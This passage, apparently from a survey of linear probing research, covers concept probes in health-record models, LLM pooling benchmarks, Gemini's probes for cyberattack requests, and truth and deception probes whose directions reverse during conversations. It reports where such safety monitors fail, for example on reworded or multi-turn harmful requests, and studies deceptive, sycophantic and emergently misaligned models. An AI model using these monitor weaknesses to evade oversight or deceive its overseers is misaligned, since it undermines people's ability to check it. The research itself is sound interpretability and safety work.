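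### Human concepts in health records

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a few studies published in 2026 and concerns coefficients, products and class labels rather than concepts that a doctor or a bank clerk would use. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on health records, says that what such models encode is still largely unexplored. A column can serve as a concept, as in Wenkmann and Garreau's tests with "sex = female", but concepts that the table doesn't list are a better test because a probe can read a column directly from the input.

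Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, adapted TCAV for this purpose. Their network was not a tabular foundation model but a recurrent network, which reads a patient's record hour by hour. It predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. One concept was bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis and so to kidney injury. The records had no simple label for it, so the researchers used treatment with any of 18 antimicrobial drugs as a substitute:

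1. Select patients who had normal kidney function, received one of the drugs and later developed kidney injury.
2. Match them with patients who developed kidney injury without these drugs, and who were similar in age, sex, length of stay and survival.
3. Train a CAV to separate the two groups, using the network's activations during the 24 hours before the injury, and test its influence on the predicted risk as in TCAV.

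The CAVs were 61% to 65% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 depending on the layer. This was significantly better than with shuffled labels, and the concept influenced the predicted risk. But the network's inputs include prescriptions, so the CAV may represent "received antibiotics" more than "has an infection". Shuffling the labels doesn't test for this. A probe on the raw records would at least show how much the network's processing added.

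Mincu and colleagues also looked for a CAV for the patient's sex, which was not an input, and found no significant one. They caution that this doesn't prove the network ignores sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong. A CAV for kidney injury itself became less accurate when they applied it to a patient's whole stay instead of the last hours before the injury. The labels offer a simple explanation, because they marked every hour of the stay as positive, including hours when the kidneys were still healthy. A less simple explanation is that the concept's direction changed during the stay, as the direction for factuality can during a conversation with a language model.

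*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) tested TabPFN v2 itself on emergency-department records. It compared each of the model's 2,304 neurons with patients' diagnoses, which were not in the table, and measured how exclusively a neuron responded to one diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 1. It did this for four prediction tasks, including hospital admission and transfer to intensive care. The best match was significant in only two tasks. The highest score was 0.73, for a neuron in layer 12 associated with congenital malformations, so no neuron responded to just one diagnosis.

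In the other three tasks, the best match was always with transport accidents, but with a different neuron each time, in layers 1, 8 and 9. The weights were the same in all three tasks, so the change of neuron is what we would expect if a concept's encoding depends on the context. This evidence is weak, because only one of the three matches was significant and the best of many thousands of pairs can easily change by chance.

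The follow-up, *ConceptTracer* by Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), used a newer 24-layer TabPFN and a different measure of association, and included only diagnoses with at least 100 cases. Fewer than 1% of neurons had a significant match. The most prominent neurons responded to conditions such as heart failure, obesity and depression, and were again spread across early, middle and late layers.

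## Large language models: finding a concept in a passage of text

A researcher who wants to probe TabPFN's answer knows which token to look at, but one looking for a concept in a passage of text does not. The passage may be 15 tokens long or a million, and a concept such as politeness may show in one word or in every sentence. The labels are also less certain, because readers disagree about whether a remark is toxic, and their judgements can be as noisy as the labels from Go comments. Single words can also be enough to predict the label, in which case a probe may only be detecting vocabulary.

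### Pooling many tokens into one vector

A linear probe takes one list of activations, but a language model produces a list for every token. Pooling combines them into one. If h₁, …, h_T are the lists for a passage of T tokens, the two most common rules are

last token: φ = h_T
mean: φ = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T.

In these models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole passage. Mean pooling weights every token equally, which dilutes a signal that appears in only a few of them (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). Max pooling takes the highest value of each activation across the tokens, so it keeps such a signal but is sensitive to outliers. If an activation is 0, 4, 0 and 0 on four tokens, last-token pooling gives 0, mean pooling gives 1 and max pooling gives 4.

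Researchers then need a direction that separates passages with the concept from passages without it. The simplest choice is the difference of means, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average pooled vector for passages with the concept and μ₀ is the average for the others. FastCAV uses a similar calculation for images.

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark by an independent researcher, compares 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, from academic tone and toxicity to hedging and causation. It contains 37,693 passages from public datasets, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. Agarwal tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. These are some of the average AUROCs:

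| Pooling rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average each quarter of the passage, then average the four results | 0.7799 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7700 |
| One random token | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7640 |
| Maximum | 0.7475 |
| First token | 0.5018 |

The best rule's average lead over the last token is statistically significant but only 0.016. On six concepts of medium difficulty, including toxicity, sentiment and frustration, the lead was 0.042 to 0.113, depending on the concept and model. Since the overall average is so low, the two rules must perform about equally on the other 11 concepts, or the last token must do slightly better.

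The top-scoring rule's lead over plain mean pooling is odd, because the two rules are nearly identical. They give exactly the same result for a passage of 400 tokens, and no token's weight differs by more than about 3% for any length from 300 to 500 tokens. The rules can differ more on toxicity and deference, where the passages are much shorter, but those are only two of the 17 concepts. Two other rules are both described as using the activations of the first token, yet they score 0.50 and 0.66, so details of the code may explain some of the ranking. A safer conclusion is that averaging over the whole passage works slightly better than using the last token for most of these concepts.

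No single way of summarising a passage's activations works best for every concept. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), probes on the last token detected rhetorical questions at least as well as probes on the mean across tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found the last token best for environmental topics and max pooling best for social and governance topics. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), the mean worked better for steering a model towards a particular language, plausibly because nearly every token shows which language a text is in.

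Agarwal also compared four ways to build the direction:

| Method | AUROC, averaged over all pooling rules |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.737 |
| Weights of a logistic regression | 0.731 |
| Main direction of variation between the classes | 0.706 |
| A version of representation engineering | 0.591 |

The best and worst construction methods differ by 0.15, about nine times the 0.016 difference for pooling, and Agarwal concludes that construction matters more. But the 0.016 is the difference between the best pooling rule and a common default. The best and worst pooling rules differ by 0.28. The two best construction methods differ by only 0.006, and the 0.15 gap comes mostly from one weak method. It is also unclear which method produced the pooling scores, because the paper describes them as results of logistic probes, but their exact average appears in the construction comparison as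 the score for difference of means.

### What the examples give away

Five concepts in PoolBench (causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation) stayed near chance under every pooling rule, and nonlinear probes did no better. Agarwal concludes that the models don't represent these concepts in a usable form at the chosen layers. However, four of the five have reported averages between 0.39 and 0.41, well below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so their probes have learned something but consistently rank examples the wrong way round.

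The way the dataset was built suggests that the probe may have learned the passages' topics instead of the concept. For these concepts, each negative example is a copy of a positive one with the words that signal the concept removed or replaced. Agarwal repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the passages and tested on the rest. Suppose a passage about glaciers that contains "because" is in the training set, and its copy without "because" is in the test set. A probe that has learned to associate glaciers with causation will give the copy a high score, although its label is the opposite. Nonlinear probes can memorise more, which would explain why they scored even lower on these concepts, by 0.008 to 0.18.

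Keeping both versions of a passage on the same side of the split would prevent this. The explanation is still a guess, and two other concepts with rewritten pairs, frustration and conditionality, scored well above chance. But until someone repeats the test with the pairs kept together, a low score is weak evidence that the models lack the concept.

For the easiest concepts, a probe could score highly by recognising the source or topic of a passage instead of the concept. The positive examples of academic tone are scientific abstracts, and the negative ones are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic style, they are summaries of bills and Yelp reviews, respectively. On Llama, even one random token per passage was enough to detect academic tone with an AUROC of 0.9998.

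A classifier that only counts words can show how much of a probe's score vocabulary explains. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which probed for two styles of moral reasoning, two such classifiers scored 1.000 on the original questions but only 0.500 and 0.438 on rewritten ones. The activation probe scored 0.594 on the rewritten questions, so it had learned slightly more than the original vocabulary. But a hand-made keyword list scored 0.750, so the new wording still contained cues that the probe used poorly.

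*Structured but Silent* (2026), which probed for the capabilities a request calls for, provides stronger evidence for probes. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama got every label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers that used only the text. On ordinary requests, the probes got every label right 94% of the time and the text classifiers 83% to 86%. Misleading wording therefore lowered the accuracy of both, but it lowered the probes' accuracy less.

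Researchers can exclude revealing words from a probe's input if they know where those words are. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on conversations whose instructions describe the assistant as either honest or deceptive. They probed only the assistant's reply, which was identical in both versions. However, attention can still copy content from the instructions into the reply's activations, as it could with the dataset column in the TabPFN experiments.

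### Proficiency and grammaticality on unseen data

Shortcuts can also come from how a collection of texts was created. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) studied 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. They trained five kinds of probe to predict each writer's proficiency level from the activations of seven embedding models, which are language models adapted to represent a whole text as one vector. They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for chance agreement. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

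| Method | Unseen essays from the same collections | Essays from an unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, on average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Baseline with three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The baseline used only the essay's length and its average sentence and word lengths. The probes' advantage over it fell from 0.141 to 0.043 on unseen collections.

A probe can easily use shortcuts in these data. About 96% of the Italian essays are at one of two neighbouring levels, so a probe that recognises Italian can make a good guess at an essay's level. Essay topics differ between collections, and so does the meaning of the labels. Some collections average three raters' judgements, while another uses the level of the student's course.

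The test itself probably accounts for part of the fall. Only English and Portuguese had two collections each, so leaving out any other collection also removed its language from the training data. Kappa also tends to be lower when the test essays cover few levels. The surface baseline fell by 0.110, which suggests that the unseen collections were harder for any method, but the probes fell further, by 0.208.

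Grammaticality carried over much better. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) built difference-of-means probes for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their examples were pairs like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", so both classes had the same topics and nearly the same words. They trained probes on one of 40 sets of such pairs, each with its own type of error, and tested them on all 40. A probe counted as successful if it outperformed probes trained on shuffled labels significantly and by at least five percentage points.

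With activations from the final token, 94% of the 1,600 combinations succeeded for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 8% for the smallest model. Across all models, leaving out tests on the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share of successes by only about 2%. Accuracy averaged 6.6% higher within a phenomenon, so the direction is partly shared across phenomena and partly specific to each.

Li and Kim also ruled out several shortcuts:

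- Probes on the token just before the error, where both sentences are still grammatical, found nothing.
- Ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable, so the researchers also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
- Only about 11% of grammaticality probes also worked for properties such as plausibility and truth.

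Probes trained on English also worked in other languages. The success rate fell only slightly for the Llama models but sharply for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Probes in this study could count as successful with low accuracy. In the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged only 66.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The experiments are good evidence for a general direction for grammaticality, but the probes would be too inaccurate to check grammar well. Their scores aren't directly comparable with the kappas for proficiency, but the contrast is consistent with how the datasets differ. Pairs that differ by one word give a probe few shortcuts, while proficiency labels reflect vocabulary, sentence structure, style and the habits of whoever assigned the level.

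### Long prompts and the probes for Gemini

PoolBench's passages are short, so it can't show how well pooling rules work on very long inputs. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that last-token embeddings became much worse as texts grew longer, while mean pooling was more stable. But mean pooling also fails if a concept occupies only a small part of a long text.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at Google DeepMind, as they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to flag user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. Such probes add very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including very long prompts containing a short harmful request.

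| Probe | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average in any window of 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but in a long passage the irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the relevant ones. If ten relevant tokens have a weight of 150 each and all the others have a weight of 1, the ten account for 60% of the total weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.15% among a million.

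The window design computes an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and outputs the highest. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower that maximum, but each extra window adds a chance of a false alarm. If each harmless window had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cut-off, 900,000 independent windows would give a 59% chance of at least one false alarm. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens makes isolated high scores less likely to trigger the probe.

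Training on long prompts also solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute. The window design worked nearly as well without long training prompts. In this setting, changing how the probe combines tokens cut the share of missed requests from 99% to 3%, a far larger effect than any sensible choice of pooling rule had in PoolBench.

No design was best on every kind of input, and other shifts remained difficult. The window probe missed 26% of harmful requests that developed over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such conversations, and 42% of requests that another model had reworded to disguise them. It missed only 2.4% of prompts that used known methods of getting around safeguards, compared with 70% for the linear probe.

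Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini classified the uncertain ones, about 8%, by reading the prompt. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since started using probes based on this work.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

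A monitor like Google's only needs to detect a concept, but steering along a direction has to change what the model writes. Agarwal tested this for every pooling rule, using a classifier to count how many more tokens expressed the concept after steering. Most average changes were within 5% of the text's tokens, up or down. The rule that ranked second at detection had an effect near or below zero on Llama and Gemma. Plain averages gave more consistent steering, but the differences between rules were barely larger than the random variation in generated text.

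Agarwal attributes the weak steering to a fundamental limit in how the models represent these concepts. For Llama, the choice of layer may be a simpler explanation. Detection worked best at layer 31, which is the last of Llama's 32 layers if the count starts at zero. Steering there, like the late edits in Othello, leaves the model almost no further computation to act on the change.

Even at a suitable layer, the best direction for detection need not be the best for steering. Suppose two activations are

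z₁ = c + n and z₂ = n,

where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated variation that averages zero in both classes. The score z₁ − z₂ equals c exactly, so a perfect probe has the direction (1, −1). But the concept affects only z₁, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower z₂, which has nothing to do with the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two kinds:

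w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Σ describes how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for this variation, as the perfect probe above does, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means. To make the comparison fair, they scaled the directions to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models at ten depths. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were, as they had predicted.

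This pattern has exceptions. In one Llama model, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better for detection and difference of means was better for steering when the concept was deception or high stakes. The reverse was true for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Probe directions can also steer well enough to be useful. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering along them had a stronger effect at higher strengths in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

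In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They used an existing truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model, instructed to answer deceptively, judged statements true or false. Removing the probe's entire direction from the activations changed 18.1% of the answers, so the answers depended on that direction.

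They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to divide up this effect. One ranking measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. Another measured how fast the model's preference for "true" over "false" changed with each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing different sets of 16 features gave these results:

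| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the answer by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score three times as much as removing the shared features, but changed only half as many answers. Removing 54 shared features raised the share of changed answers to 27%. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features matter for the answer. However, the features in the top row had the largest effect of any set of 16, and Tiwari and colleagues chose them using only the probe and the activations, without looking at the model's answers. The probe was informative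 when combined with how active each feature was.

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changed answers were not more honest. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, while removing an equal number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%. This gap was smaller than in the main test. All these results come from one layer of one model. They also measure something narrower than the Stockfish removal experiment did, because a changed answer shows that a feature has an effect, but not how much worse the model would be without the concept.

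## Large language models: a factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

A truth probe can monitor a conversation only if its direction keeps the same meaning from one message to the next. In January 2026, researchers showed that this meaning can change in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Before any conversation, their probe scored true answers above false ones. After a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of some Indian spiritual traditions, it scored false answers about chakras above true ones but still ranked answers about general facts correctly.

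### Scoring a true answer against a false one

The team wrote yes/no questions whose correct answer was "yes" as often as "no", so recognising either word would not help a probe. They added each question to the end of a conversation as a user message, followed by an answer in the model's turn, and recorded the activations at the answer token. They did this with both the true and the false answer for each question. The probe was a logistic regression trained on generic questions.

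If s(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, before the sigmoid, the margin is

M = Σ [s(q, true answer) − s(q, false answer)],

summed over all questions. Two invented questions show how it reverses:

| Question | True answer | Before: true / false | After: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the idea of chakras originate in India? | Yes | 2.0 / −1.5 | −0.5 / 1.0 |
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? | No | 1.0 / −0.5 | −1.0 / 1.5 |

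Before the conversation, the margin is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. Afterwards it is −1.5 − 2.5 = −4.

Raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the margin. The vision probes that partly transferred to new kinds of image needed a new midpoint or scale. A new midpoint can't correct a negative margin, because the answers are in the wrong order. But the margin is a sum, so a few questions with extreme scores can dominate it.

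### Opposite day

In the simplest test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The script then includes false replies, such as the claim that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. Within a few exchanges, the direction for factuality reversed, as did a similar direction for ethics. Gemma's accuracy on generic questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

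In an ordinary conversation, the true answer is also the one the model is likely to give, so a probe trained only on such conversations may detect the expected reply rather than the truth. The expected reply is false on opposite day, which could explain the reversal. The team therefore retrained the probe on examples from both empty contexts and opposite day, with each answer labelled by whether it was true. They found a direction that worked in both, so the truth was still linearly decodable while the model was giving false answers.

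They then tried the retrained probe after two longer conversations, one about chakras and one about whether the model is conscious. The margin for generic questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions about each conversation's own topic turned negative. The original probe gave similar results. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy in an empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
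|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret, because people can reasonably dispute some answers about machine consciousness.

### Replays, arguments and stories

The researchers gave Gemma these conversations as finished scripts, with its replies already written. Even a script written by a different model could reverse the direction. The effect was similar when Gemma generated its own replies.

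In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A longer version of the chakras conversation adds an exchange in which the user asks the model to review the earlier replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakras partly recovered but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

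Stories changed Gemma's margins much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the script presented as Gemma's own, hardly changed them. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed them more. False claims in a text are therefore not enough to cause a full reversal, though two stories are a small sample.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Larger models may adapt more, or the smallest one may be worse at following a long conversation. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports a related difference between relevant and random context. Relevant context rotated truth vectors more in larger models, while in smaller models it mainly changed the vectors' length. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, reproduced the opposite-day reversal. It couldn't be tested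 on the consciousness conversation because it got only 52.2% of those questions right even in an empty context.

### Steering can reverse too

To steer the model, the researchers needed a direction that was active before the answer. They trained another probe on the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes". In an empty context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to every question. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly the same effect as in an empty context. Testing the direction in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee that it will have the same effect in another.

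This was a different direction at a different token, so the experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction itself influences answers.

### Did the facts change, or only the role?

The reversal could mean that the conversation changed what the model represents as true. Because the weights stay fixed, such a change could come only from the context, as with the shifting encodings in TabPFN. A good truth probe should also respond to relevant context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of a picture, such as children playing in water, followed by a claim that the children are wet. The description should raise the probe's score for the claim. The probes responded to such premises, but often to irrelevant ones too. Moving a premise's activations along a truth direction shifted the later claim's score, which suggests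 that these directions play some part in the model's inferences.

The argument between two copies counts against a lasting change, because the margin reversed again as soon as the other side spoke. The Gemma researchers think it more likely that the model represents answers according to the role it is playing. This explanation also fits the weak effect of stories, which are explicitly fictional. A model's role can drift even when nobody asks it to play a character. In one conversation in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its usual assistant persona while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress.

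But deliberate role-play doesn't always move a truth probe much. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a truth probe to score false claims that the person would have believed, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Prompting changed the scores little, and training on 300 in-character answers raised them by only 0.05. When challenged, the trained model defended these claims just 14% of the time.

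Two other kinds of training had deeper effects. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in the wider test. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a model whose internal representation of truth has changed may contradict itself without lying, which would mislead a lie detector that assumes the model has one fixed belief.

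A model told to be Darwin is openly pretending, as in a story, whereas nothing in the chakras conversation indicates that the model is playing a part. That might explain why the probe's output changed so much more in Gemma, but the two studies also used different models, statements and scores. A direct comparison would use Sturgeon and colleagues' challenges on Gemma after the chakras conversation. If Gemma gave up its false answers at the first objection, the better explanation would be that it had taken on a temporary role.

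### Did the direction ever mean "factual"?

A third possibility is that the probe had learned something that merely accompanies truth in ordinary conversations. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this on linear probes from earlier work. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, asked them questions, and compared each persona's false answer with the ordinary assistant's true one. At first, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. They then put both answers after the same persona prompt.

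In a separate test of compliance, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
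| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the prompt demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe almost always scored the obedient false answer higher than the true one. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its scores under the persona prompts are better evidence, and they stayed above 0.9 in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B.

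So at least one direction in Gemma still works during brief role-play. Its training data resemble the opposite-day examples, yet the probe retrained on opposite day still reversed in long conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and leave longer conversations to future work. If their probe also reversed after the chakras conversation, the cause would have to be something other than the shortcuts they removed. Other shortcuts probably exist, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their shortcut tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

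In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested a probe on a shorter exchange. Tran trained it to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose both when the model corrected a wrong answer and when it repeated one. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

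Tran's results could also reflect a mixture of truth tracking and a general rise in scores for second answers. The score fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, as a truth probe's should. Comparing true and false answers at the same turn, as the margin does, would remove any general rise. The pattern held for new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3-8B gave some support after Tran cleaned up its answers. It did not hold for new questions in four other models.

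### Whose belief does a probe read?

Researchers usually train truth probes on simple statements such as "Paris is in France", which is true, which most people believe, and which a helpful assistant would say. Nothing in these examples trains a probe to distinguish the three properties. The properties no longer coincide when a text contains someone who is wrong.

Language models have to keep track of characters who may be mistaken. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on stories about such characters, and could decode both the character's belief and that of an all-knowing observer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model resembles an author who can write many characters, and that the assistant is one of these characters. On this view, it makes more sense to attribute beliefs to the assistant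 than to the network. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the idea explains.

Truth directions found without labels can also reverse during a conversation. Contrast-consistent search, the best-known method for finding them, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can meet this condition. They also expected it to remain hard to distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. In the Gemma experiments, many directions found by contrast-consistent search fell below chance after a conversation, even on the generic questions that the supervised probe still ranked correctly.

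This problem is much smaller for AlphaZero's network. It evaluates one position at a time, always for the side to move, and both players can see the whole board. Its training never requires it to represent a player who is mistaken about where a bishop is. The label for "bishop pair" depends only on the board, so no earlier conversation can make a different answer appropriate.

Othello-GPT is a closer comparison, because its direction for "mine" means "black" on one move and "white" on the next. Researchers found a similar pattern for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. The same sets applied whether the user or the assistant was speaking. If a model also encoded truth relative to the speaker, a probe trained only on a reliable assistant would reverse when the speaker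 became unreliable. But a linear probe could still recover the truth in the opposite-day experiment, so speaker-relative encoding can't fully explain the reversal.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that directions for traits such as assertiveness also differ between personas, and that these differences affect how well the directions work for probing and steering.

Maia-2, which imitates chess players of different ratings, is the nearest chess equivalent to a language model that imitates many speakers. Its probes transferred well between ratings, but they decoded only facts that every player can see. A harder test would use positions where weak and strong players disagree about who is winning, and check whether a probe trained on the correct evaluation at high ratings reverses when Maia-2 imitates a beginner.

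## Moving probes to new models and new architectures

The Gemma experiments varied the conversation while keeping the model's weights fixed. In practice, a probe also has to work on new weights, because developers fine-tune, distil and compress their models and eventually replace them with different architectures. How well a probe might keep working after these changes depends on why a weighted sum of activations can recover concepts from a nonlinear network.

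### Why linear probes work on transformers

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for the reason in the transformer's design. Much of a transformer's computation is nonlinear, but some of its parts read the residual stream through a fixed matrix. The final readout, which gives every possible next token a score, is one of these parts. Another is the part of an attention head that determines what it copies from one token to another. The argument has four steps:

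1. Let W be one of these matrices and h(c) the activations in context c, meaning a text and a position in it. Suppose that a fixed weighted sum of W's outputs, with weights φ, gives the value of a concept in every context.
2. This sum is also a weighted sum of the activations, w·h(c), with w = Wᵀφ. Neither W nor φ depends on the context, so w doesn't either.
3. Two contexts with the same value of the concept give the same w·h(c). Their activations can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to w.
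4. Everything that matters for this output then lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. For a yes/no concept, the subspace is a single direction.

For example, if w = (1, 0), the activations (3, 5) and (3, −2) both give 3. They differ only in the second number, which has no effect on this part of the network.

If linear readouts cause linear encodings, a network with a nonlinear readout should be able to use other encodings. Saurez and colleagues tested this by training a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small neural network in place of the usual readout. In this arithmetic, numbers run from 0 to 96, and a/b is the number that leaves remainder a when multiplied by b and divided by 97. The transformer reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe trained on the same activations reached only about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. With other random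 starting weights, the transformer sometimes arranged its numbers in a circle, a known solution for this kind of arithmetic, and in those runs the linear probe worked too.

The experiment shows that a nonlinear readout allows a nonlinear encoding but doesn't require one. By contrast, if a network with a linear readout is 95% accurate, a linear probe on its last layer can be equally accurate, because the readout is itself a linear probe. This doesn't explain why linear probes also work in earlier layers or for concepts that the network never outputs. For instance, AlphaZero's policy and value heads are nonlinear, yet many chess concepts were linearly decodable from the blocks before them. Training may be part of the reason. Saurez and colleagues describe their argument as complementary to a 2024 account by Jiang and colleagues, which derives linear directions from next-token prediction and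 the way gradient descent works.

### A fixed direction for the output, not for the human concept

Step 1 already contains most of the conclusion, because if one weighted sum gives a concept's value in every context, a fixed direction for that concept follows almost immediately. It is difficult to determine whether "factual" or "polite" meets this condition, and the theorem can't be used to do so.

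The theorem also covers only what the network reads out. Gemma's readout matrix is the same in every conversation, so "the next word is *yes*" needs a fixed direction in the last layer, but "*yes* is the true answer" does not. On opposite day, the next word and the true answer differed, so the factuality direction could reverse without contradicting the theorem. The same distinction fits the results from games and tables. Othello-GPT had a fixed direction for "mine", which determines the legal moves, but not for "black". TabPFN's predicted label had a fairly stable encoding, while the coefficients behind it may not have had one.

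Another gap, identified by Saurez and colleagues, is that the information an attention head uses to choose which tokens to attend to need not have a fixed direction. The head makes this choice by multiplying two readings of the residual stream, one from each token. Jenner and colleagues' probe for Leela's third move also multiplied two readings in this way.

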